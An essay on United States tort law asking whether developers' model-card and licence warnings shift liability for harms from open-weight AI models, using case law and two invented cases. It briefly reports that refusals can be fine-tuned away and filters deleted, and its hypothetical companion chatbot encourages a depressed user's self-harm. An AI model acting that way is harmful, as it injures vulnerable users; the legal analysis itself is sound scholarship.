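# Whether Developers' Warnings Shift Responsibility for Harms from Openly Released AI Models

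## What developers release and what their warnings say

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its weights, the numerical parameters set during training, are public. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model and publishes the weights, usually publishes two documents with them. A model card describes the model's uses, limits, tests and risks, and a licence sets the terms for using it. Both tend to contain warnings that the model makes certain kinds of mistakes, that certain uses are prohibited, and that anyone who builds a product on it should add their own safety measures.

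If the model later contributes to someone's injury, the developer can point to those warnings, but it is unsettled whether they discharge its legal duty to the injured person. In the United States, that question falls mostly to tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which people sue for injuries. Almost no court has yet applied those rules to open weights, so lawyers argue by analogy from older products, such as drugs, industrial chemicals and machinery, to a file that its maker gives away and cannot take back. How well the analogy holds depends a good deal on what the developer releases, to whom, and what wording accompanies the release.

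### From the developer to the person harmed

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) avoid the term "open source" because many "open" releases include the weights and little else, while the developer keeps the training data and often the full code. The weights alone are not enough to rebuild a model, but they are enough to run it and to fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data so that it behaves differently.

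The number of people who can do this in practice depends on the model's size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models, the smaller of which runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, so a hobbyist can run it at home. Amazon's Ergo, a coding model released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German trade-press reading of its licence and running costs, the smallest official version takes up 626 GB and needs at least four of the newest data-centre chips. Ergo is therefore for companies that own or rent servers.

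A developer usually releases a model by uploading its weights to a hosting site, most often Hugging Face, which held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. A deployer, meaning a person or company that builds the model into a product or service for others, downloads the weights and writes an app around them. Other people download the same weights, train them further and upload the result as a derivative model, which deployers may also use. The user types into the app and often does not know which model it runs on. Sometimes the model also harms a bystander, meaning a person who has neither used it nor seen any warning.

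The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, mapped this chain in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, after a workshop it held with the software site GitHub in April 2024. The paper uses the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent. The developer can screen its training data, and both the developer and anyone who adapts the model can build in content filters. Hosting sites can take down models tailored to produce such images, app makers can add detection and a way for users to report abuse, and social media platforms can limit the spread. Each step depends on somebody choosing to take it, and the Partnership warns that in a chain this long, there can be responsibilities that no one takes on.

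The roles also overlap. Amazon trained Ergo and sells access to it through its cloud service, Bedrock, but customers can also download the same weights from Hugging Face (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). The chipmaker NVIDIA is both an adapter and a developer. NVIDIA made Cosmos-Reason2-2B, a small model that interprets video for robots and cameras, by further training Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A robotics firm that downloads NVIDIA's model is therefore two steps from Alibaba, which did the original training.

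### Control kept and control lost

With a hosted model, the developer runs the software on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, illustrates the control this allows. The company monitors use of its Claude models to enforce the policy, and it can warn a customer or slow, limit or end the customer's access. Real-time safeguards can block outputs before anyone sees them. A hosted developer can also correct a fault once, and every customer gets the corrected model.

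Publishing the weights ends nearly all of this control and oversight. OpenAI says in the gpt-oss card that attackers could retrain the models to get around their refusals "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". It can publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone switch. OpenAI's help page says the company does not receive the data people send to copies they host themselves, unless they choose to share it or use one of its managed hosting partners, and that it does not help with setup or debugging. A developer that hosts its own model might notice a user in distress or a customer whose app keeps producing dangerous answers, but the developer of a downloaded model learns of such things only if somebody reports them. OpenAI provides a web form for these reports.

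Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. A deployer may thus make a reasonably safe model less safe without meaning to.

Customers also want developers to give up this control. Amazon (2026) says it published Ergo's weights because customers want to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data. A company that wants to keep its data in-house does not want the developer to monitor how it uses the model.

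Control over an openly released model often moves to whoever runs the server. If a deployer uses the model through a cloud service, the cloud company may be able to monitor and cut off use much as Anthropic can. The Partnership on AI makes the same point about hosting sites that run models for their visitors. Outside control disappears only when someone runs the model on a private machine, where nobody else can intervene.

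A developer still controls a model before publishing it, and can test it, delay it, or release it in stages. Mistral, a French developer, opened its Large 4 model to the public through its own servers on 6 October 2026 and scheduled the weights for 27 October. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, described the interval as a testing period with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Mistral could still have changed its plans during that period, but it published the weights later that month.

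Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with it by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. The company concluded that even then the model stayed below its threshold for "High" capability. It also found that on most of the biological tests, some existing open model already scored at or near the same level. This was a serious effort that went beyond a warning, but the tests covered catastrophic misuse, so they are of little help in judging how a retrained version might treat a depressed teenager.

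Another safeguard is an output filter, which is separate software that checks what goes into a model and what comes out, and blocks harmful content. OpenAI calls its own combination of trained-in refusals and outside checks "defense in depth" in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. On a hosted service, the developer can run the outside checks itself, but someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained-in refusals and has to install the outside checks separately.

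Developers do offer filters for this, such as Meta's Llama Guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open-weight models that check each message against a written policy the deployer supplies. Using a filter means running a second model and accepting some delay, which gives a company that sells conversation an obvious reason to skip it. OpenAI itself cautions that its filter is probably not the right replacement for its hosted moderation tool where replies must be fast.

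### Four kinds of warning

Model cards and licences contain four kinds of warning: statements of limits, bans on uses, advice to test and filter, and disclaimers of liability. The same document often contains several kinds, but each calls for a different response from the reader.

Statements of limits describe what the model does badly. In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI cautions that the models "do not replace a medical professional" and are not for diagnosing or treating disease. This warning ends a paragraph in which OpenAI recommends the models for global health work. Just before that recommendation, the company reports that the larger model nearly matches o3, its leading model at the time, on a test of health conversations.

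NVIDIA's card for *Cosmos-Reason2-2B* lists more specific limitations, which an engineer can use. The model may misread video with fast camera movement, low light with heavy blur, overlapping people and objects, or several people doing different things at once. Elsewhere NVIDIA warns much more vaguely that the output "can generate all forms of texts, including what may be considered toxic". NVIDIA entered "None Known" under the heading for life-critical impact, although it names autonomous vehicles among the uses and its sample code includes a prompt asking whether it is safe to turn right.

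Developers usually ban uses in the licence or in an acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden purposes that the licence makes binding. According to KIberblick, Amazon's policy for Ergo forbids uses such as fraud and attacks on other people's computer systems, as well as deliberately circumventing the model's safeguards. Versions with the safeguards removed were nonetheless circulating on Hugging Face by 2 December, one day after the release. Amazon also states that it neither designed nor tested Ergo for uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and that the model is not for people under 18.

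Under the October 2025 version of NVIDIA's Open Model License, a user may remove a guardrail, but the licence ends automatically if the user does so "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". This is rather like Anthropic's power to close an account, but much weaker in practice because the model file still works after the licence ends. To stop the user, NVIDIA would have to find out about the removal, identify the user and go to court. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although Meta's licence prohibited it.

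Guardrail clauses are not universal, even within one company. NVIDIA (2026) has since published a second set of terms, the Open Model Agreement, which has no guardrail clause and does not mention the company's ethics rules. It grants an irrevocable licence, and its only termination clause applies to people who bring patent or copyright suits. A developer's warnings can become weaker over time, so anyone assessing a release has to check which terms came with it.

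Advice to test and filter matters most for companies building on a model, and some developers word it much more strongly than others. OpenAI writes that in some contexts "developers and enterprises will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections on its hosted products. It words this fairly gently and doesn't specify the contexts, but it plainly admits that the downloaded model comes with less protection than its own service.

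NVIDIA's model card says that "Users are responsible for ensuring safe integration of this model, including implementing guardrails". It also calls for extra testing before deployment, with data from the intended use. Amazon goes further by putting deployers' responsibilities in binding terms. KIberblick reads these terms as requiring the deployer to provide human oversight, testing and notices to end users when Ergo informs decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law.

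Disclaimers of liability are meant to settle in advance who pays for harm, not to describe how the model behaves. Under both sets of NVIDIA terms, the company supplies the model "AS IS", without warranties, and the user assumes the risks. NVIDIA also states that it will not be "liable to You" for damages, in negligence or otherwise, except where the law requires it. "You" means the person or company that accepted the licence, so the clause does not settle whether NVIDIA is liable to anyone else.

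NVIDIA relies on an indemnity to cover claims by third parties. The user promises to cover NVIDIA's losses from "any claim by any third party" connected with the user's use of the model. This does not stop the third party from suing, and the indemnity is worth only as much as the user can pay. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence with its own "as is" clause.

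All four kinds of warning can fail to reach people who use the model or its answers. To download Cosmos-Reason2-2B from Hugging Face, a person must tick a box to accept the licence and confirm that they are an adult, so the first recipient is at least shown the terms. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the licence, but neither set of NVIDIA terms expressly requires them to include the model card, which states the specific limits. An app's customers receive the model's answers but not the model itself. The October 2025 licence requires a company whose product uses a Cosmos model to display the credit "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" on its website, in its documentation or in a similar place, but neither set of terms expressly requires the company to show its customers a warning. Amazon does require notices to end users, but only for certain decisions.

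### Negligence and defective products

Two bodies of tort law are the likeliest routes for someone who wants to sue a developer. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The person suing, the plaintiff, has to prove four elements:

- Duty: the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm to people in the plaintiff's position.
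- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken. Courts commonly weigh how likely and how serious the harm was against the burden of preventing it.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the connection between the two is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.
- Damage: the plaintiff suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates. Bodily injury plainly qualifies. Purely emotional or financial harm qualifies in fewer circumstances.

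A plaintiff must prove each of these elements to win, and a developer may use a warning to contest more than one of them. It may argue that a clear warning was all the care the situation required, so there was no breach, or that a deployer who read the warning and ignored it is the real cause of the harm.

Products liability law makes commercial suppliers answer for harm from defective products, so it starts with the condition of the product. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked bottle, and the maker is liable however careful it was. For model weights, this would be something like a corrupted file, and it is probably the least important of the three here because every download is a copy of the same file. A design defect affects every unit. In many states, the plaintiff proves it by showing that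 the maker could have adopted a reasonable, safer design at acceptable cost. For a model, the argument would be about training data, safety training, or built-in protections that are harder to remove. A warning defect exists when the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by giving reasonable instructions or warnings and did not. Model cards bear most directly on warning defects.

Products liability may not apply to free downloads at all. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the areas where products liability has limited scope, and defends negligence as a better basis for claims about general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan argues that these models have so many different uses and users that a flexible standard suits them better than rules written for consumer goods. Much of the earlier scholarship on AI liability leaned toward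 products liability.

### The app case and the bystander case

Two invented cases make these rules easier to apply.

In the app case, a small company downloads a free open-weight chat model and builds a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner. The model card warns that the model can respond badly to people in distress, advises deployers to run an output filter, and links to one that the developer provides for free. An engineer at the company reads the card, but the company leaves out the filter because it slows the replies and adds to the server bill. One subscriber, an adult with severe depression who has never seen the model card, talks to the chatbot every night for two months. The chatbot starts agreeing with the user's most hopeless statements and one night encourages an act of self-harm that leaves the user permanently injured. The filter would probably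 have caught that exchange. The company had the conversations on its servers but never looked at them, and the developer had no access to them.

In the bystander case, an anonymous person downloads an open-weight image model. The licence forbids making sexual images of real people without their consent, and the developer ships the model with a filter that blocks nudity. Working on a home computer, the person deletes the filter with a few lines of code, trains the model further on photographs from a neighbour's social media page, and makes sexual images of her. The person posts the images online, where her colleagues find them. She needs treatment for anxiety, gives up her job, and never learns who did it.

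Several of the safeguards that the Partnership on AI lists for such images were not available in her case. There was no app maker to add detection, and the altered model never went back to a hosting site that could have removed it. That leaves whatever the developer did before release and whatever the social media platform did afterwards. Her losses are also emotional and financial, which negligence law treats more cautiously than physical injury. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover some losses of this kind, but the proposal concerns models that themselves behave much as a human wrongdoer would, whereas here a person used the model as a tool to do wrong.

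## Whether a developer who gives a model away owes a duty of care

If a developer owes no duty of care to the person harmed, it wins a negligence case whatever its model card contains. Developers of open models can argue that they owe no duty because they charged nothing and often never knew who took the model. Makers of drugs and machinery usually can't make these arguments. American courts have not settled whether they work for open weights, but older law mostly weighs against them, at least where someone suffers a physical injury.

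### The general duty and its exceptions

American judges often start from the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement binds only the courts that adopt it. Under section 7(a) of the Restatement on physical and emotional harm, a person "ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care" when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm.

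According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a company owes a duty of care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty doesn't depend on a price, a contract or earlier dealings between the two sides, but it does require conduct that creates a risk. A passer-by who sees a stranger drowning hasn't created the risk, and generally has no duty to rescue them. A developer that uploads weights has acted, and so looks more like a person who lends out a car with bad brakes.

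Judges, not juries, decide whether a duty exists. Choi (2024) observes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that nobody contests duty in most negligence cases. But a ruling of "no duty" applies to a whole category of claims, so it ends a case before anyone looks at how carefully the developer tested its model. Under section 7(b) of the Restatement, courts should make such rulings only in exceptional cases and for a policy reason they can state.

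Some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable or too hard to administer. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI misuse as they have over guns. By contrast, the Florida Supreme Court held in *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which followed the 2001 anthrax attacks, that whoever keeps anthrax owes a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Ramakrishnan cites the case as an example of courts keeping the duty where the defendant let a dangerous thing be stolen and the harm was highly foreseeable and severe. Open weights fit neither line of cases well. The developer gave the model to everyone, so nobody stole it, and most misuse of a chat or image model is much less deadly than anthrax.

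A developer asking for an exception could argue that a free release is too distant from its eventual victims. Choi thinks some courts might accept that nobody could have foreseen those particular victims, although others would treat this as a question of causation. The developer could also point to the cost of liability. Ramakrishnan, who generally favours negligence liability for developers, hesitates over a model that defames someone after a stranger has trained out its safeguards and reposted it, because allowing such claims might make open release prohibitively expensive.

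In the app case, these arguments look weak. The developer published a chat model, companies predictably build companion apps on chat models, and the user suffered a bodily injury. The injury is also harder to call unforeseeable because the developer warned in its model card that the model could respond badly to people in distress. That warning may help the developer show that it took care, but it also helps the plaintiff show that the developer knew of the danger.

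### Losses that are not physical

Section 7(a) covers physical harm. The neighbour in the bystander case suffered anxiety and lost her income, and the duty is much narrower for those losses.

Courts allow negligence claims for purely emotional harm in a few settings, such as when a parent watches a careless driver kill a child, as in *Dillon v. Legg* (California, 1968), when the plaintiff was also in danger of physical injury, or when the parties have a special relationship, like that between an undertaker and the family of the dead. Selling someone a product has rarely been enough. In *Gupta v. Asha Enterprises* (2011), a New Jersey appeals court held that a restaurant owed vegetarian diners no duty to protect them from the distress of having eaten its meat, and it also denied them recovery in products liability. Choi reports that courts have become somewhat less strict about requiring a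 physical impact or symptoms, which might help a plaintiff whose anxiety has made her ill.

The classic case on purely financial loss is *Ultramares v. Touche* (New York, 1931). Accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client, and a lender who relied on it lost its money. The court denied recovery because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, as distinct from financial loss that follows from an injury to the plaintiff's body or property. If self-harm leaves the app's subscriber unable to work, the lost wages follow from a bodily injury and count as damages, whereas the neighbour may lose the same salary and recover none of it. Choi notes that a minority of courts compensate pure economic loss where they can confine it to an identifiable group or amount, and some have made an exception for data breaches.

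Ramakrishnan regards these gaps as a defect in the law but would not close them with a general duty to avoid causing distress. Such a duty might let users sue a developer for retiring a chatbot they had grown attached to, and some ChatGPT users described something like grief when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025. Ramakrishnan's narrower duty, for models that behave like wrongdoers, would do little to help the neighbour, whose claim may fail because of the kind of loss she suffered, before a court considers the licence or the deleted filter.

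### Free releases and products liability

A plaintiff with a physical injury might prefer to sue in products liability, because some states don't require proof of carelessness for some defects. Section 1 of the Institute's separate Restatement on products liability applies to anyone in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. Under section 20(b), that includes companies that provide products, even for free, to promote their use or "some other commercial activity", so a cosmetics company can be liable for defects in its free samples.

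Ramakrishnan applies these sections to a case in which a teenager downloads an open model and it induces self-harm because the developer never adequately tested for that tendency. Products liability arguably applies if the developer released the model for commercial advantage. One such advantage is "commoditizing the complement," in which a company gives away something customers use alongside its main product so that they buy more of the main product. A release with no commercial motive is almost certainly outside products liability. Negligence applies in both situations unless a court makes a policy exception.

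By that test, most of the large releases look commercial. Amazon also sells access to Ergo, and NVIDIA sells the chips that run its free models. A university laboratory or a hobbyist who uploads a derivative model is in a different position. Some cases in between will be harder to classify, such as a start-up that releases a model mainly to attract investors.

Ramakrishnan argues that if courts extended products liability to every release, whatever the motive, they would hold the wrong people liable, because products liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution and not only the maker. Suppose a developer with no commercial motive releases a model that will tell a plainly suicidal user where to find tall buildings nearby. A hobbyist downloads it and puts it online as part of a free app. If the developer's non-commercial release counts as distribution, so does the hobbyist's, and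 the hobbyist becomes liable for a defect in someone else's model.

A court could excuse the hobbyist on the ground that most of the reasons for strict liability don't apply. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), a California appeals court gave three: the defendant can make the product safer or press the manufacturer to do so, may be the only party the injured person can sue, and can spread the cost of compensation along the supply chain. A hobbyist has no leverage over the developer and no way to spread costs, so only the second reason could apply. But Ramakrishnan warns that the law becomes less predictable as judges make more exceptions for AI.

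All of this assumes that a model is a product, which is also unsettled. A Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025. A California state judge decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but let the negligence claims against them go ahead. The early chatbot ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* favours product status, though it concerned a finished app, not a file of weights.

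### Whether weights have a design

Ramakrishnan names Catherine Sharkey of New York University as probably the most prominent defender of products liability for AI. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Sharkey drew on the American treatment of medical devices, which are subject to both regulation and products liability, and where lawsuits help reveal information about risks. Critics say that a products claim is about the finished product and leaves out the people who made it. Sharkey answers that a plaintiff can cite the developer's choices, including training settings, data cleaning and model testing, as evidence of a defect.

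Ramakrishnan grants that a plaintiff can do this but doubts that jurors would give such choices their proper weight. The main stage of training is an automated search by trial and error, in which weights are "discovered rather than designed". Yet under California's standard instruction on design defects, jurors must weigh the design's benefits against its risks and consider whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. This test suits a complaint about a system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) that told the model to please the user no matter what. It is much less suitable if the developer tested too little and missed a tendency that nobody designed. Under the ordinary negligence instruction, jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted, so they can assess the testing directly.

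The argument seems strongest for that first, automated stage. Afterwards, developers train a model to refuse some requests and to handle others with care. A jury could easily see a missing refusal as a design choice, so the companion chatbot's tendency to encourage self-harm could be seen as either a result of the automated stage or a design choice.

Another objection is harder for Sharkey's side to answer. Ramakrishnan argues that although products liability now protects bystanders, it still tends to measure safety by what the product's users expect. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of the fertiliser used in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court dismissed their product-defect claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The neighbour would face the same difficulty, because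 the image model did what its user wanted once its filter was gone, and her own expectations would not count.

The two sides may be closer than this exchange suggests. Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for some egregious kinds of model behaviour. Sharkey and the torts scholar Kenneth Abraham have since argued for different rules for different uses of AI. Their *Untangling AI Liability* rejects both treating all AI as a product and treating all of it as a service governed by negligence.

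### Gifts and charitable immunity

*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) traces the common assumption that open-source developers are immune from suit to charitable immunity, a doctrine that American courts have largely abandoned. Under that doctrine, a charity did not have to pay for injuries it negligently caused. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) recounts its history. Massachusetts adopted the doctrine in 1876, and about forty states had it by 1938. In *Georgetown College v. Hughes* (1942), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found no good reason to excuse a charitable institution for a lapse that would make a charitable individual liable. Most states dropped the immunity over the following decades, partly because affordable liability insurance became widespread.

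Giving a product away has never done much to protect a business from liability. Under section 406 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, a manufacturer that gives or lends out its goods in the course of business is liable as if it had sold them. However, the Institute reserved its strict liability rule for sellers, so section 406 is most useful to a plaintiff who can prove negligence.

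Choi finds the closest parallel in donated food and blood. As charitable immunity faded, legislators worried that food donors would stop giving. California passed a protective law in 1977, every other state followed within ten years, and Congress added a federal law in 1996. Under the federal law, a person who donates apparently wholesome food in good faith is liable for the harm it causes only in cases of gross negligence (roughly, especially bad carelessness) or intentional misconduct. Nearly every state bars strict liability for blood but still allows negligence claims. These laws reduce donors' liability without eliminating it, and Choi proposes much the same for donated code. People who release code would be liable for gross negligence or for falling below the customary practice of their profession. Choi would extend the principle to open weights. Until a court or legislature adopts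 something like this proposal, the ordinary duty of reasonable care is the starting point.

The best reply to Choi concerns liability's effect on sharing rather than the charity of giving a model away. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that several proposed reforms, including wider liability for what others do with a model, would discourage the development of the best open models. Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* would keep fault as the general rule but exempt AI that is both non-commercial and fully open source.

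Volunteers have a sympathetic case against owing a duty of care. Choi describes XZ Utils, a data compression tool that is installed on hundreds of millions of computers and that one man, Lasse Collin, maintained as an unpaid hobby. Someone in that position earns nothing from the project, probably has no insurance, and can stop working on it. Yet the ordinary negligence standard requires a hobbyist who trains a model to take the same care as a paid expert doing the same work. A 1997 federal law limits the liability of individuals who volunteer for non-profit organisations, but it does not obviously cover a lone developer who uploads a derivative model from home.

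The history of food donation suggests that fear of liability deters donors, though perhaps more than the risk warrants. Walmart's refusal to donate food over this fear helped push the 1996 law through Congress. Yet according to research that Choi cites, as of 2006 nobody had documented a lawsuit against a food donor, either before or after the law passed.

The objection also carries much less weight for a large company than for a volunteer. Amazon and NVIDIA can buy insurance and pay for testing, and they give models away for business reasons. Wu's exemption would protect hobbyists but not companies like these. Choi's higher threshold would protect both, but it would leave some people injured by a developer's carelessness without compensation. It also would not satisfy everyone who supports open source, because Choi hopes that some liability will discourage casual amateurs, and many supporters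 value open source for letting amateurs take part.

### Code as speech

Developers can also argue that the First Amendment protects them, because software is text and publishing text is speech. Some early courts accepted this argument for source code, notably in disputes about encryption software around 2000. Choi reports that most courts have since given software little protection, because code also does things when someone runs it. Choi would still protect researchers who publish code as part of academic discussion. Published weights seem to have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because they are billions of numbers that hardly anyone can read, and people download them to run the model.

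Developers have a better precedent for harm caused by the words a model produces. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate what they had picked and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that products liability covers physical things and not the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product.

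The developer of a chat model will want courts to treat it like the publisher of the encyclopedia. Ramakrishnan considers a model that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is edible and concedes that the First Amendment may protect its developer. Tort law itself might also protect the developer. In an essay on negligent AI speech at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the law professor Jane Bambauer notes that the rules on duty have historically absorbed free-speech principles. A judge who worries about speech can therefore find that there is no duty without deciding the constitutional question.

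*Winter* probably does not cover the app case. Putnam printed the same pages for every reader, while the chatbot composed its replies for one depressed person over two months. The developer might answer that it had even less to do with the harmful words than Putnam did, since nobody had written them when it published the weights. But the plaintiff would be complaining about how the developer trained and tested the model, and no book publisher does anything similar. The image model case is even less like *Winter*, because the neighbour's harasser used the model as a tool and learned no false facts from it.

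### What a licence disclaimer can do

A developer that owes a duty of care may still try to exclude it by contract. According to Choi, the conventional view is that courts enforce "as is" clauses and limits on liability between the parties unless the terms are unconscionable (grossly unfair), and let the contract displace tort claims where the loss is only financial. If a faulty open model ruins a company's product launch, the company will probably have to bear its own lost sales.

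A disclaimer may not protect a developer from a claim for personal injury. The policy writer Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that courts rejected such disclaimers for physical goods in the middle of the twentieth century, although they have mostly survived for software. Under section 18 of the products Restatement, a commercial distributor of a new product cannot use a disclaimer to defeat an otherwise valid claim for harm to a person. If a court treats model weights as a product, even a user who accepted the licence might be able to sue over an injury. The developer would then do better to argue that the user knew of the particular danger and chose to accept it, which some courts treat as a reason to reduce or remove the duty.

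Anyone who never accepted the licence is not bound by it. The app's subscriber agreed, at most, to the app company's terms, and the neighbour agreed to nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that parties can sometimes limit the general duty by contract, but the duty does not come from contract, so a developer can owe it to someone with whom it has no agreement.

Ball would like contracts to play a larger role and suggests that AI companies and their customers could write compensation for bystanders into their agreements in return for protection from tort suits. A reader commented under the essay that the hard question concerns a careless developer and an injured stranger who have no contract with each other. The reader is right under current law, because two companies cannot sign away a third person's right to sue. The protection Ball proposes would need legislation.

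The developer can still use its model card against the neighbour or the subscriber as evidence of the care it took, although the card's terms don't bind them. An "as is" clause is almost worthless as evidence of care because it makes nobody safer. An instruction to run a particular filter, with a link to it, might have prevented the subscriber's injury if the app company had followed it.

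## When a model card counts as an adequate warning

A link to a filter helps the developer in court only if the model card containing it was an adequate warning. A warning is adequate if its content, its prominence and the way it reaches people are reasonable for the danger and the audience. Length alone doesn't make a card adequate, and one well-placed sentence can be enough.

### What the law expects

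Under section 2(c) of the products Restatement, a product has a warning defect only if leaving out a reasonable warning makes it "not reasonably safe". Much the same standard applies in negligence. Justice Cordy noted in *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001) that in both negligence and warranty claims, Massachusetts courts ask whether the defendant acted reasonably. Warranty claims are the state's version of products liability. The standard therefore matters even if a court decides that openly released model weights are not a product.

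Massachusetts courts hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field. They excuse a missing warning only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen the risk or found it through reasonable testing before the sale. If competent developers would have tested long conversations with distressed users, a developer in that state could not defend a gap in its model card by saying that it never ran such tests.

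The buyer is not the only person entitled to a warning. Chief Justice Durrant (2021), in *Feasel v. Tracker Marine*, described an accident on a fishing boat fitted with a safety lanyard, a cord that stops the engine if the driver goes overboard. The driver wasn't wearing it when the boat struck something in the water and threw out both him and his passenger, Craig Feasel. The boat then ran in a tight circle, as boats without a driver tend to do, and its propeller hit Feasel at least three times. People in the industry call this circling the "circle of death", yet the lower appeals court found that none of the makers' warnings mentioned it.

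The Utah Supreme Court held that makers owe passengers a duty to warn, because a user is anyone who enjoys the benefit of a product, even passively and without having bought it. By that definition, the app's subscriber would probably count as a user of the model. But the court did not require makers to warn every user directly. It followed comment i to section 2 of the products Restatement and considered how grave the risk is, how likely an intermediary is to pass the warning on, and how feasible and effective a direct warning would be.

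Makers need not warn of obvious dangers, and the developer of a chat model can argue that everybody now knows chatbots make mistakes. Whether a danger is obvious depends largely on how specifically it is described. When a Utah police officer's vest failed against high-velocity ammunition, the state's Supreme Court let a jury decide whether a reasonable user would have found that particular limit obvious, even though everybody knows body armour doesn't stop every bullet. Similarly, a small app company may know that chatbots get facts wrong without knowing that the model it uses starts to agree with a depressed user's most hopeless statements after weeks of conversation.

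A less obvious danger arises when someone alters the model. In a 2005 decision, a New York appeals court wrote that a manufacturer may be liable for failing to warn of the consequences of using a machine after its safety devices have stopped working, and that even a substantial modification does not rule out liability for failure to warn. Fine-tuning is the nearest equivalent to modifying a machine. Even well-meaning fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and a New York jury might expect a developer that knows this to say so on the model card.

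The same New York court extended the duty to anyone a missing warning exposes to a foreseeable risk. That includes some bystanders, but it does little for the neighbour in the image case. A warning protects a bystander only by changing what the user does, and better wording on the card would not have stopped the person who deleted the filter, who already knew what the model could produce and wanted it.

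### The old assumption that people heed warnings

Developers would be in a stronger position under an older rule. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute published in 1965, sets out strict liability for sellers of defective products. Under comment j, a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that is safe when people follow the warning is not defective. Under this rule, a chat model that is safe with the recommended filter would not be defective, even if nobody installed the filter.

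The Institute abandoned that approach in its 1998 Restatement on products liability. Its reporters, the scholars who drafted the text, called comment j "unfortunate language" because a warning may not reach a product's users, and users may not be paying attention or may not have enough motivation to comply. Two of these problems arise in the app case, since the subscriber never saw the card and the company's server bill weakened its motivation to comply.

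The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) is one of the best-known rejections of comment j. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel rim when it exploded. A red and yellow label on the tyre prohibited that combination, explained why the tyre would burst, and showed a worker being thrown into the air. Martinez ignored every instruction on the label, but he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he thought the rim was the right size. His employer had also not given him a working tyre-mounting machine.

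The court upheld the verdict for Martinez on a claim about the tyre's design, and a warning is no substitute for a safe design. The case also shows how a very good warning can fail, since Martinez could have understood every word of the label and still believed that it did not apply to him. An engineer might likewise read that a model is unsuitable for people in crisis and think the warning irrelevant, because the company is building an entertainment app and does not regard its subscribers as patients.

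The dissenting justices would have held that the label made the tyre reasonably safe as a matter of law. They noted that few reported accidents of this kind involved tyres with that label, which is some evidence that most mechanics heeded it. The majority agreed that this was relevant and might persuade many juries, but thought it could not decide the case by itself.

Some courts have instead used comment j's assumption to help plaintiffs, by presuming that a person would have heeded an adequate warning if the seller had given one.

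### Specific about the hazard and how bad it is

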